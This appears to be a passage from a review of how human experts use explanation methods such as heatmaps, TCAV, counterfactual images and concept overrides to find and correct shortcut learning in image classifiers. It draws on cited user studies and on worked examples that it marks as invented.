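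These ratings are an imperfect measure of how well people find shortcuts. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps helped. People may also notice a shortcut but not mind it. A rating of 3 could come from someone who saw the canyon but thought the dogs were right, or from someone who saw nothing wrong. Sixt, Schuessler and others considered asking the same kind of question in a later experiment, but found in pilot studies that people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. An experiment on shortcuts should ask people directly what the classifier relies on.

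### When nobody mentions the shortcut

People auditing a real classifier usually don't know which shortcut to look for. To test this case, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning.

The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no warning. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, as in the 2020 study, and this time some of them saw only the outputs. The others also saw heatmaps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced the classifier. These were the median ratings:

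| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound, warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the classifier with the shortcut, and after a warning, only the TCAV group did. The researchers conclude that explanations are ineffective if people don't know about the shortcut, but the table supports a slightly milder conclusion. Unwarned people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw influential training images or only outputs rated the two the same. Heatmaps and TCAV scores therefore gave people some reason for doubt, but not enough to clearly reject the classifier.

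The researchers also tested the explanations by computer, using X-rays of hands. A classifier had to place each hand in one of five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital's tag to the training images of one class, children before puberty. They then measured how often adding the shortcut changed the output to that class:

$$SC = P\big(f(x+s)=j \mid f(x)\neq j\big)$$

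Here $x$ is an image without the shortcut, $x+s$ is the same image with it, $f$ is the classifier and $j$ is the class linked to the shortcut. If a classifier puts 100 untagged X-rays in classes other than "before puberty", and adding the tag moves 90 of them to that class, its score is 0.90. The researchers counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

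Researchers compared heatmaps of tagged X-rays with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. Depending on the method, the average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 when the classifier relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it ignored the tag. Heatmaps can therefore highlight a tag that has no effect on the output, so someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the tag may see this as confirmation whether or not it does.

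Heatmaps were much worse at revealing a shortcut that is hard to see. When the classifier relied on a blurred background, their similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.21. A radiologist who knew about the blur would still have had trouble finding it in these heatmaps.

TCAV had a different weakness, in that it could miss the tag unless someone thought to test for it. A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that a specialist would examine, such as the finger joints and the wrist, and the researchers tested these as concepts. TCAV could reveal the tag when they tested it too, but when they tested only the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores for the sound classifier and the one that relied on the tag. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a developer whose requirement list contained only items a radiologist had approved would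 have seen no clear sign of the problem.

Automatic concept discovery would not have solved this problem. ACE can test the tag only if the tag has its own image segment. The segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of the images the researchers tried, and it didn't work for the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing how well different kinds of explanation can reveal a shortcut that is not known in advance. Such a measure could help a developer choose a method, because an explanation that contains no trace of a shortcut can't help anyone find it. But software may detect a trace that is too faint for a person to see, or that a person would not recognize as a shortcut. Developers still need experiments to find out whether people can spot the shortcut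 from the explanation.

### Counterfactual images, concepts and plain examples

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people about each feature separately, because asking them to rate a classifier leaves their reasons unclear. They invented two kinds of animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky's movable legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. The researchers could change the animals' colour, shape and posture, and the background colour, one at a time.

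The researchers biased the training images so that Stretchies with ambiguous legs were more often red and Peekies with ambiguous legs more often blue. Blocks also tended to be rounder in clear images of Stretchies. They then trained a classifier, which classified 96.7% of the test images correctly, and changed one feature at a time. Moving the legs changed 42% of its outputs, and changing the colour changed 7%. The effects of shape (4%) and background (3%) were similar in size, but changing the shape shifted the output in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background shifted it at random. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape were relevant, and that background and posture were not.

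The participants were 240 crowd workers with academic degrees. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their assigned explanation, and had to pass a comprehension test after each one. The researchers assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Plain examples:** 50 images in five columns, sorted from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy".
- **Counterfactual images:** rows in which one animal gradually changed from Peeky to Stretchy.
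- **Concepts:** groups of images with highlighted regions that software had identified as a concept.

The counterfactual images came from the classifier itself, not from a separate generator. The classifier turned an image into a list of numbers $z$ and computed its score as $w^T z + b$. Unlike most networks, it could also run backwards and turn the numbers into an image. The researchers added a multiple of $w$ to the list:

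$$z' = z + \alpha w$$

This changed the score by $\alpha w^T w$. For example, if $w^T w$ is 4, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 raises the score by 2. Running the network backwards from $z'$ then gave the altered image. Using the same network avoids the objection that a second one may add its own changes.

The researchers had 192 participants after excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. The table shows the share who correctly judged whether each feature was relevant; guessing would give 50%.

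| Feature | Correct answer | Plain examples | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactual images and plain examples did not differ significantly overall (P = 0.441). But counterfactual images were much better for colour, the hardest bias to see, and this difference remained significant after correction for testing several features. Auditors usually need more help with faint shortcuts than with obvious ones, so the average understates the value of counterfactual images.

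They also caused false alarms. As the animal changed, the background changed by 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the colour on the same scale. Twenty-one people mentioned noticing the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Others decided that such a small change didn't matter. Using the classifier itself to make the images had removed one source of misleading changes, but people could still give too much weight to a real change.

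People shown concepts did worse than guessing for every feature. More than four-fifths of them thought the irrelevant background mattered, and about two-thirds thought colour did not. Many expected a relevant feature to appear as a complete, consistent highlight. When the software highlighted a whole animal, they couldn't tell whether this meant its colour, shape or posture. The study tested only one way of finding and presenting concepts, so these results don't apply to TCAV, where a person chooses the concept.

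### What an explanation adds to plain examples

People who saw the counterfactual images scored 84.5%, which is 34.5 percentage points better than guessing but only 3.7 points better than the plain-example group, who saw 50 sorted images. Without that group, the counterfactual images would have looked far more useful. People could get most of the same knowledge about this classifier by comparing images and outputs.

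That is why Schüßler recommends including plain examples in every experiment of this kind. He also cites a study by Borowski and others in which people had to work out which of two images would activate part of a network more strongly. The researchers added real example images as a simple comparison and were surprised that these helped people more than synthetic pictures of what that part responds to.

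The comparison also matters because the methods take different amounts of time. Someone can sort a dataset by the classifier's score in minutes, while each generator in DeGrave and colleagues' audit of skin classifiers took at least a week to train. If both methods reveal the same shortcut, the developer should use sorting.

To make the comparison fair, Sixt and colleagues showed the same number of images in each condition, because people might otherwise do better simply by seeing more. They had also checked in an earlier study that the task was hard enough for another method to improve on plain examples. Of the 43 people who used plain examples in that study, only 49% recognised that colour was relevant.

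Sorted examples may help less in a real dataset than they did with the invented animals, which varied in only a few features. Two photographs of moles with different outputs could differ in lighting, hair, age and many other ways at once, while a counterfactual image changes fewer of these features. It would make sense for an expert to look at sorted examples first, then use counterfactual images to examine features that are hard to separate.

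### What expertise changes

Knowledge of machine learning seems to matter little for simple readings of explanations. Schüßler reports that the advantage of real images in Borowski and others' work held for both lay people and machine-learning experts in a second study with 23 participants. Most testers in the 2020 dog-breed experiment had machine-learning experience, but many still failed to reject the classifier that relied on backgrounds. Experience did help the practitioners who used Balayn and colleagues' interface, perhaps because their search was more open-ended.

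None of the experiments above compared domain experts with other people. The participants were crowd workers, people from a university mailing list or others with mixed experience of machine learning. Sixt and colleagues invented animals so that prior knowledge would not affect the results and anyone could become an expert on them within minutes. This makes the comparison between explanations cleaner, but it also excludes the prior knowledge a dermatologist would use in an audit.

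A dermatologist could do better than a crowd worker because she knows more candidate features. She may recognise that a dark patch is a pigment network, or that a blue mark comes from a surgeon's pen. She can also tell whether a feature is medically relevant. Participants in the experiment with the invented animals did not have to make that kind of judgement.

An expert's knowledge could also mislead her. The participants in the 2020 experiment knew enough about dogs to see when a breed was wrong, and they judged the classifiers mainly by whether the labels were correct. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would do the same in a subject they know nothing about. An expert can check labels more easily than anyone else, so she may be more inclined to treat correct labels as evidence that the classifier is sound, even when they come from a shortcut.

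This is the main reason not to apply results about single cases to dataset checks. If an experiment found that specialists overrule more wrong outputs than trainees do, that would be good evidence about who should supervise the classifier in a clinic. But the specialists might do better only because they read the image better, without ever looking closely at the explanation. To learn whether they are also better at finding shortcuts, researchers would have to give both groups classifiers with known shortcuts and mostly correct outputs.

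### How expectations distort the reading

Balayn and colleagues saw confirmation bias in practitioners who settled on a theory about the bird classifier after a few images. The bias is hard to avoid with heatmaps because many of them fit more than one theory. Suppose an ornithologist is 80% sure that the classifier uses the bird and not the cactus. She looks at a photograph of a woodpecker clinging to a cactus, and the heatmap covers the bird. If this happens 90% of the time when the classifier uses the bird, and 60% of the time when it uses the cactus, she should now be

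$$\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.6} \approx 86\%$$

sure. That is hardly more than before, but it may feel like proof.

She would learn more from a photograph of another kind of bird on a cactus. Suppose the classifier would label it "woodpecker" 5% of the time if it used the bird, and 95% of the time if it used the cactus. If it labels the photograph "other bird", she should be about 99% sure that it uses the bird. If it labels the photograph "woodpecker", her confidence should fall to about 17%. Confirmation bias makes people less likely to look for such photographs, because they already think they know the answer.

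People can also be too strict about evidence against what they believe. Some of Sixt and colleagues' participants saw both blue and red Stretchies and concluded that colour was irrelevant, and most of them missed the colour bias. Participants who looked for a tendency, such as Stretchies being red more often, coped better with exceptions. An ornithologist could make the same mistake by dismissing the cactus as a clue after seeing one correctly labelled woodpecker without a cactus.

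Another problem is anchoring, in which people start from the first judgement or number they see and adjust it too little. If an ornithologist sees "woodpecker, 97%" before the heatmap, she may look for reasons why the classifier is right. If she first writes down her own answer from the photograph alone, the classifier's output can't influence that answer, but it may still affect how she reads the heatmap.

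Some of the results above, such as the technical crowd workers' tendency to expect correct outputs, look like anchoring. But those workers may have reasonably assumed that a classifier is right most of the time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show some people the output first and have others make their own judgement first, which none of the experiments here did.

The dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' study were better protected from bias than most participants because they didn't know the classifier's outputs, so they could not adjust their descriptions to match.

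### Warnings and additional readers

Writing down expectations before looking at explanations should make it harder to excuse a shortcut afterwards, but none of these experiments tested that directly. In the closest comparison, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) gave half of their participants a warning. It led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifier only when they had TCAV scores, and it did not change the classifier's median rating among those who had heatmaps.

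So knowing what to look for is not always enough. If an expert has put hospital tags on her list of forbidden evidence, a score for how much the classifier relies on tags will help her more than heatmaps she has to interpret. The 2022 study's computer tests suggest the same. To check for a visible shortcut with heatmaps, she needs images that contain the shortcut and heatmaps for the class it predicts. Looking at untagged X-rays, or at the evidence for another class, can easily falsely reassure her.

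Asking several people is another possible remedy. How well it works depends on the explanation and on how the developer combines the answers. The figures below are based on the shares of people who called a feature relevant in Sixt and colleagues' experiment, and on the assumption that people make mistakes independently of each other.

| Feature and explanation | One reader | At least one of three | At least two of three |
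|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (relevant), plain examples | 59% | 93% | 64% |
| Colour (relevant), counterfactual images | 82% | 99% | 92% |
| Colour (relevant), concepts | 32% | 69% | 24% |
| Background (irrelevant), plain examples | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| Background (irrelevant), counterfactual images | 21% | 51% | 11% |

If the developer follows up everything that at least one reader mentions, three readers shown plain examples would find the colour bias 93% of the time. This approach also produces more false alarms, especially with counterfactual images, where at least one of the three would wrongly mention the background about half of the time. Requiring two readers to agree removes most of these false alarms. But with the concepts, it also makes the group worse than one person at finding the colour bias, because most people misread the concepts.

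A developer should normally follow up a feature even if only one reader mentions it, because missing a shortcut usually does more harm than a false alarm that someone can check in an hour. When each check takes a lot of time or money, such as one that requires new photographs from another hospital, it makes more sense to follow up only the features that most readers mention.

Real readers will do less well than the table suggests, because three dermatologists who look at the same counterfactual images are relying on the same faint change in the background, and if one misses it, the others are likely to miss it too. Showing one of them sorted examples instead of the counterfactual images would probably help more than adding a fourth reader.

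## Testing an expert's finding and correcting the classifier

Suppose an ornithologist studies the explanations and says that the woodpecker classifier relies on cacti. This is a hypothesis about the classifier, and it can be wrong however well she knows birds. The heatmaps may highlight cacti that have little effect on the output. The highlighted region may matter because of something else in it, such as the bright sand around the cactus. Or the cactus may matter only in the dozen photographs she saw. A developer can test the hypothesis by changing only the cactus and running the classifier again.

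### Adding, removing and moving the cactus

The developer can remove the cactus from photographs that have one, add it to photographs that don't, or move it within the picture. The bird, the lighting and the crop should stay the same. Any edit can leave traces that affect the output, so each one needs a control, such as removing an equally large patch of plain desert. If $f$ is the "woodpecker" score, the average effect of removing the cactus from $n$ photographs, beyond the effect of editing itself, is

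$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{-\text{patch}}) - f(x_i^{-\text{cactus}})\right]$$

where $x_i^{-\text{patch}}$ is photograph $i$ without the patch of desert and $x_i^{-\text{cactus}}$ is the same photograph without the cactus. These invented scores are for a classifier that uses both the bird and the cactus:

| Edit | Photographs | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
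| Remove the cactus | 90 woodpeckers with a cactus | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Remove a patch of desert | The same 90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Add a cactus | 90 other birds without a cactus | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Add a rock of the same size | The same 90 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Move the cactus to the other side of the bird | 90 woodpeckers with a cactus | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Removing the cactus lowers the score by 0.33 (0.88 − 0.55), and adding one raises it by 0.35 (0.48 − 0.13). Moving the cactus barely changes the score, so the classifier responds to its presence, not its position. If removing the cactus had lowered the score but adding one had not raised it, the classifier might use cacti only in combination with something else, such as a barred back.

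An average drop of 0.33 could mean that every score fell by 0.33, or that half fell by 0.66 and the rest stayed the same, so the developer should also count how many outputs change. Looking at the edited pictures also helps. If the software removes a cactus but leaves its shadow, the classifier may respond to the shadow, and the test will understate the effect.

### Comparing accuracy with and without the cactus

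Unedited photographs provide a second check, as long as the developer compares birds of the same class. Suppose the classifier gets these results (also invented):

| Photographs | Correct with a cactus | Correct without a cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpeckers | 88 of 90 (98%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Other birds | 5 of 10 (50%) | 88 of 90 (98%) |

The cactus seems to help the classifier recognise woodpeckers and to mislead it about other birds. But ten photographs are too few to measure accuracy precisely. With 4 correct out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is about 12% to 74%. The ten woodpeckers without a cactus may also have been harder to recognise for another reason, such as dim forest light.

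Edited photographs keep the light constant but may look artificial. Real photographs avoid that problem, but they differ in many ways. If the classifier appears to rely on the cactus in tests with both kinds, the ornithologist is probably right.

### Balancing the training data

A cactus can't help predict the class if it is equally common in both classes. In the original 200 photographs, 90 woodpeckers and 10 other birds appear with a cactus. The developer could collect 80 more woodpeckers without a cactus and 80 more other birds with one, which would give 90 photographs of each combination. Discarding photographs until each combination has 10 takes much less work, but leaves only 40 for training.

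Balancing removes only the shortcut that someone has identified. If the 80 new woodpecker photos were all taken in one forest in winter, snow may become the next shortcut. The images needed for balancing are also sometimes rare. For example, a hospital may have few X-rays that show a chest drain in a patient whose lung never collapsed.

Software can create some of the missing images by copying a training image, changing the irrelevant feature at random and keeping the label. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* tests this on small pictures of clothes, each with a 16-pixel patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training images but was random in the test images. Without correction, a network classified 97% of the training images correctly but only 48% of the test images. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised test accuracy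 to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. However, a simulated user marked every patch correctly, and a cactus is much harder to change convincingly than 16 pixels.

### Removing learned patterns

Some classifiers compare parts of an image with patterns that they learned in training, so a person can inspect the patterns and delete bad ones. Xie, Zaccagna and colleagues (2024), in *IMPA-Net*, built one for brain scans. It decides whether a tumour is a high-grade glioma, which is usually aggressive, or a slower-growing low-grade one. It learned 50 patterns for each class, all of them patches from training images. For a new scan, it finds the part most similar to each pattern and uses the ten highest similarities to compute a score for each class $c$:

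$$S_c = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \omega_i^{c}\, s_i^{c}$$

Here $s_i^c$ is the similarity to pattern $i$ and $\omega_i^c$ is that pattern's weight. The high-grade pattern with the largest weight (0.737) had a similarity of 8.020 to part of one tumour, so it added about 5.9 to the high-grade score.

The reviewers checked where each pattern was most active and rejected it if that area was in healthy tissue, in one of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles or outside the brain. They rejected 13 "background" patterns, six high-grade and seven low-grade, and report that 86% of the patterns were relevant. Rejecting 13 of 100 would leave 87%, but two low-grade patterns also looked like duplicates, which may explain the difference.

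Excluding the background patterns raised accuracy from 85.59% to 92.12%. An ordinary network with the same convolutional layers reached 97.30%. Excluding a useful shortcut would normally lower accuracy on test images from the same collection, so these patterns probably caused errors and were not a reliable clue to the class.

The exclusion did not stop the classifier from using the background. A pattern taken from a tumour can match something else in a new scan, and patterns from the cores of low-grade tumours sometimes matched ventricles. Xie and colleagues considered the explanation trustworthy for only 81.17% of the correct outputs.

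The paper's abstract says that two radiologists assessed the patterns, but the main text says that one author assessed them first, and two other authors then reviewed only the ambiguous ones and agreed on a verdict. If the first reviewer confidently accepted a bad pattern, nobody else would have caught it. At a minute per pattern, a second full review would have taken 100 minutes. Readers of such a study need to know how many people saw every item and whether they worked independently.

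Experts could also reject patterns during training. Parise and Mac Namee proposed this for medical images in *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning* (2024), but their only experiment used simulated labels and no experts.

### Letting experts override concepts

A concept bottleneck model chooses the class from scores for named concepts, so a doctor can change a score she disagrees with and see the new output. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied such overrides with two separate groups in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

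The experts were 12 doctors, either consultants or trainees, with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images as malignant melanoma or seborrheic keratosis. The model could detect 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right for 70% of these images. The lay participants were 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. Some had an accurate model, and others had one the researchers had deliberately made worse.

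| Result | Experts, skin images | Lay people, blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who made overrides | 7 of 12 | 23 of the 52 who could |
| Agreement with the model when they made no override | 81.8% | 77.1% |
| Agreement with its first output when they made overrides | 65.6% | 76.7% |
| Agreement with its final output when they made overrides | 65.6% | 83.3% |

The doctors' overrides generally made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 overrides changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the doctors gave weight to different concepts. The doctors' accuracy was almost the same with overrides (78.6%) and without them (78.0%).

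When the doctors didn't override any concepts, they agreed with the model more often than it was right. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust, and it may be, but the doctors may also have left the concepts alone on easy images, where the model was more likely to be right. The study had only 12 participants, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Seeing the concepts raised the lay people's accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one, and the overall improvement was statistically significant (P = 0.042). Overrides did not significantly improve accuracy. With the worse model and no heatmaps, people who used overrides scored 84.3%, compared with 75.7% for those who could have used them but didn't. But people chose whether to use overrides, so those who used them may have been more careful players.

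An override corrects one output but doesn't change the classifier, so the doctor has to notice the same mistake again on the next image. An override can still be a small test. In 45 of their 93 overrides, the experts set an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once, often to see how the diagnosis would change. Such tests can show how the diagnosis depends on the "plaque" score, but not which part of the image produced that score.

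### Penalising reliance on marked regions

A developer can also train a network to pay less attention to regions that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty for this, and the sugar beet researchers adapted it. Their training procedure minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

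The first term penalises wrong answers:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} c_k\, y_{nk} \log p_{nk}$$

For image $n$ and class $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, $p_{nk}$ is the network's probability for that class, and $c_k$ adjusts for unequal class sizes. The last term, $L_{\text{weights}}$, is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, a common penalty that keeps the weights small.

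The middle term contains the expert's knowledge:

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}} \sum_{k} c_k \log p_{nk}$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 at positions she has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative $g_{nd}$ measures how strongly the network's probabilities respond to a tiny change in $h_{nd}$, the value at position $d$ in its last convolutional layer. If the derivatives at two marked positions are 0.3 and 0.1, their squares add up to 0.10. Multiplying this sum by $\lambda_1 = 20$ gives a penalty of 2.

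The researchers had 2,410 images of leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. The network identified diseased discs from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar around diseased discs reflected light differently, so it was a good clue in the laboratory, but it wouldn't work in a beet field, where there is no agar.

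The researchers simulated the plant biologist's corrections during training by applying her one rule about the background to every image, instead of having her correct each explanation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased discs, so guessing would give 50%.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
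| Background replaced with its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The last two rows are good evidence that the correction worked, because they don't rely on heatmaps. The correction may be incomplete, since the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 percentage points when the background changed. Either it still used the agar a little, or the plain backgrounds interfered with its classification.

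The correction failed for a second network, which was trained on ordinary colour images. The researchers tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network still used the background to some extent. Leaf tissue shows fewer signs of disease in the three colours these images record, so the network had less evidence to use instead of the background.

### When the heatmap improves more than the classifier

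The sugar beet researchers chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the heatmaps, so good heatmaps afterwards are weak evidence that the correction worked. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how misleading such heatmaps can be. They placed small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a tint over the whole image. No experts took part, because the team already knew which pixels belonged to the clothes.

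Some of their corrections penalised heatmaps for covering anything except the clothes, or rewarded them for matching the clothes' outline. These corrections raised the share of the heatmap that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers assigned the shortcuts at random, they raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on additional images that showed only the clothes raised it by up to 4.8 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each correction by its accuracy on the same test images.

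Training on the clothes alone helped most with the coloured square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothes and so remains when the rest of the image is removed. The same would apply to a skin classifier that relied on pink lighting.

The heatmaps may have improved more than the classifier partly because the penalty uses derivatives, which measure the effect of tiny changes. If the "woodpecker" score has levelled off near 1, making the cactus slightly paler may not change the score, while removing the cactus could still lower it a lot. The heatmap gains were also larger for methods based on derivatives than for methods that hide parts of the image.

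Better markings may produce better results. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalties on heatmaps can be useful when the target has a causal basis. They cite Talies and others, who based their target heatmaps for finding cracks on the physical stress around the crack's tip.

Experts can easily miss that a correction has improved only the heatmap. Finzel (2024) says in *Human-Centered Explanations* that experts usually look for structures that fit their knowledge. If a network has been trained to highlight the bird, they will find such a structure in its heatmap. In an online study by the sugar beet researchers, 106 people watched a simulated model learn a simple rule. People who saw explanations pointing to a wrong rule trusted the model less than the others did, although its predictions were the same. Improving the explanations alone could therefore restore trust that the classifier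 doesn't deserve.

### Repeating the test after a correction

The developer should repeat the edits from the first test on the corrected classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues add two useful measurements. One is accuracy when the shortcut appears at random. The other compares accuracy on images that contain only the object, $A_{\text{object}}$, with accuracy on images that contain only the shortcut, $A_{\text{shortcut}}$:

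$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A negative value means that the shortcut alone is a better guide to the classifier's outputs than the object alone. For the cactus classifier, the shortcut-only images would show a cactus, with "woodpecker" as the expected output, or empty desert, with "other bird" as the expected output. The results for three versions might look like this (the figures are invented, but the first version matches the earlier accuracy table):

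| Measurement | Original | Trained with a heatmap penalty | Trained with cacti placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap on the bird | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy on ordinary test photographs | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy with cacti placed at random | 71% | 73% | 86% |
| Accuracy on the bird alone | 68% | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the cactus or empty desert alone | 88% | 86% | 54% |
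| $\Phi$, in percentage points | −20 | −16 | +31 |

The last four rows show that the third version now relies mainly on the bird, while the second has hardly changed. Yet the second version's heatmaps look best, and it is more accurate than the third on the ordinary test photographs because using the cactus still helps a classifier there.

A classifier may do poorly on a bird against a plain grey background partly because the picture looks unlike an ordinary photograph. If the developer cuts out the bird to make a shortcut-only image, the hole may still have the shape of a woodpecker. In one of their training methods, Dembinsky and colleagues avoided a similar problem by covering the object with a circle.

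Randomly placing cacti in photographs tests only whether the classifier relies on cacti. The corrected classifier may now rely on sand instead, so the ornithologist should look at a new set of explanations, and the developer should test any feature she names. It would also help to test the classifier on unedited photographs from a region that supplied none of the training images, including photographs of woodpeckers without cacti and of other birds with cacti.
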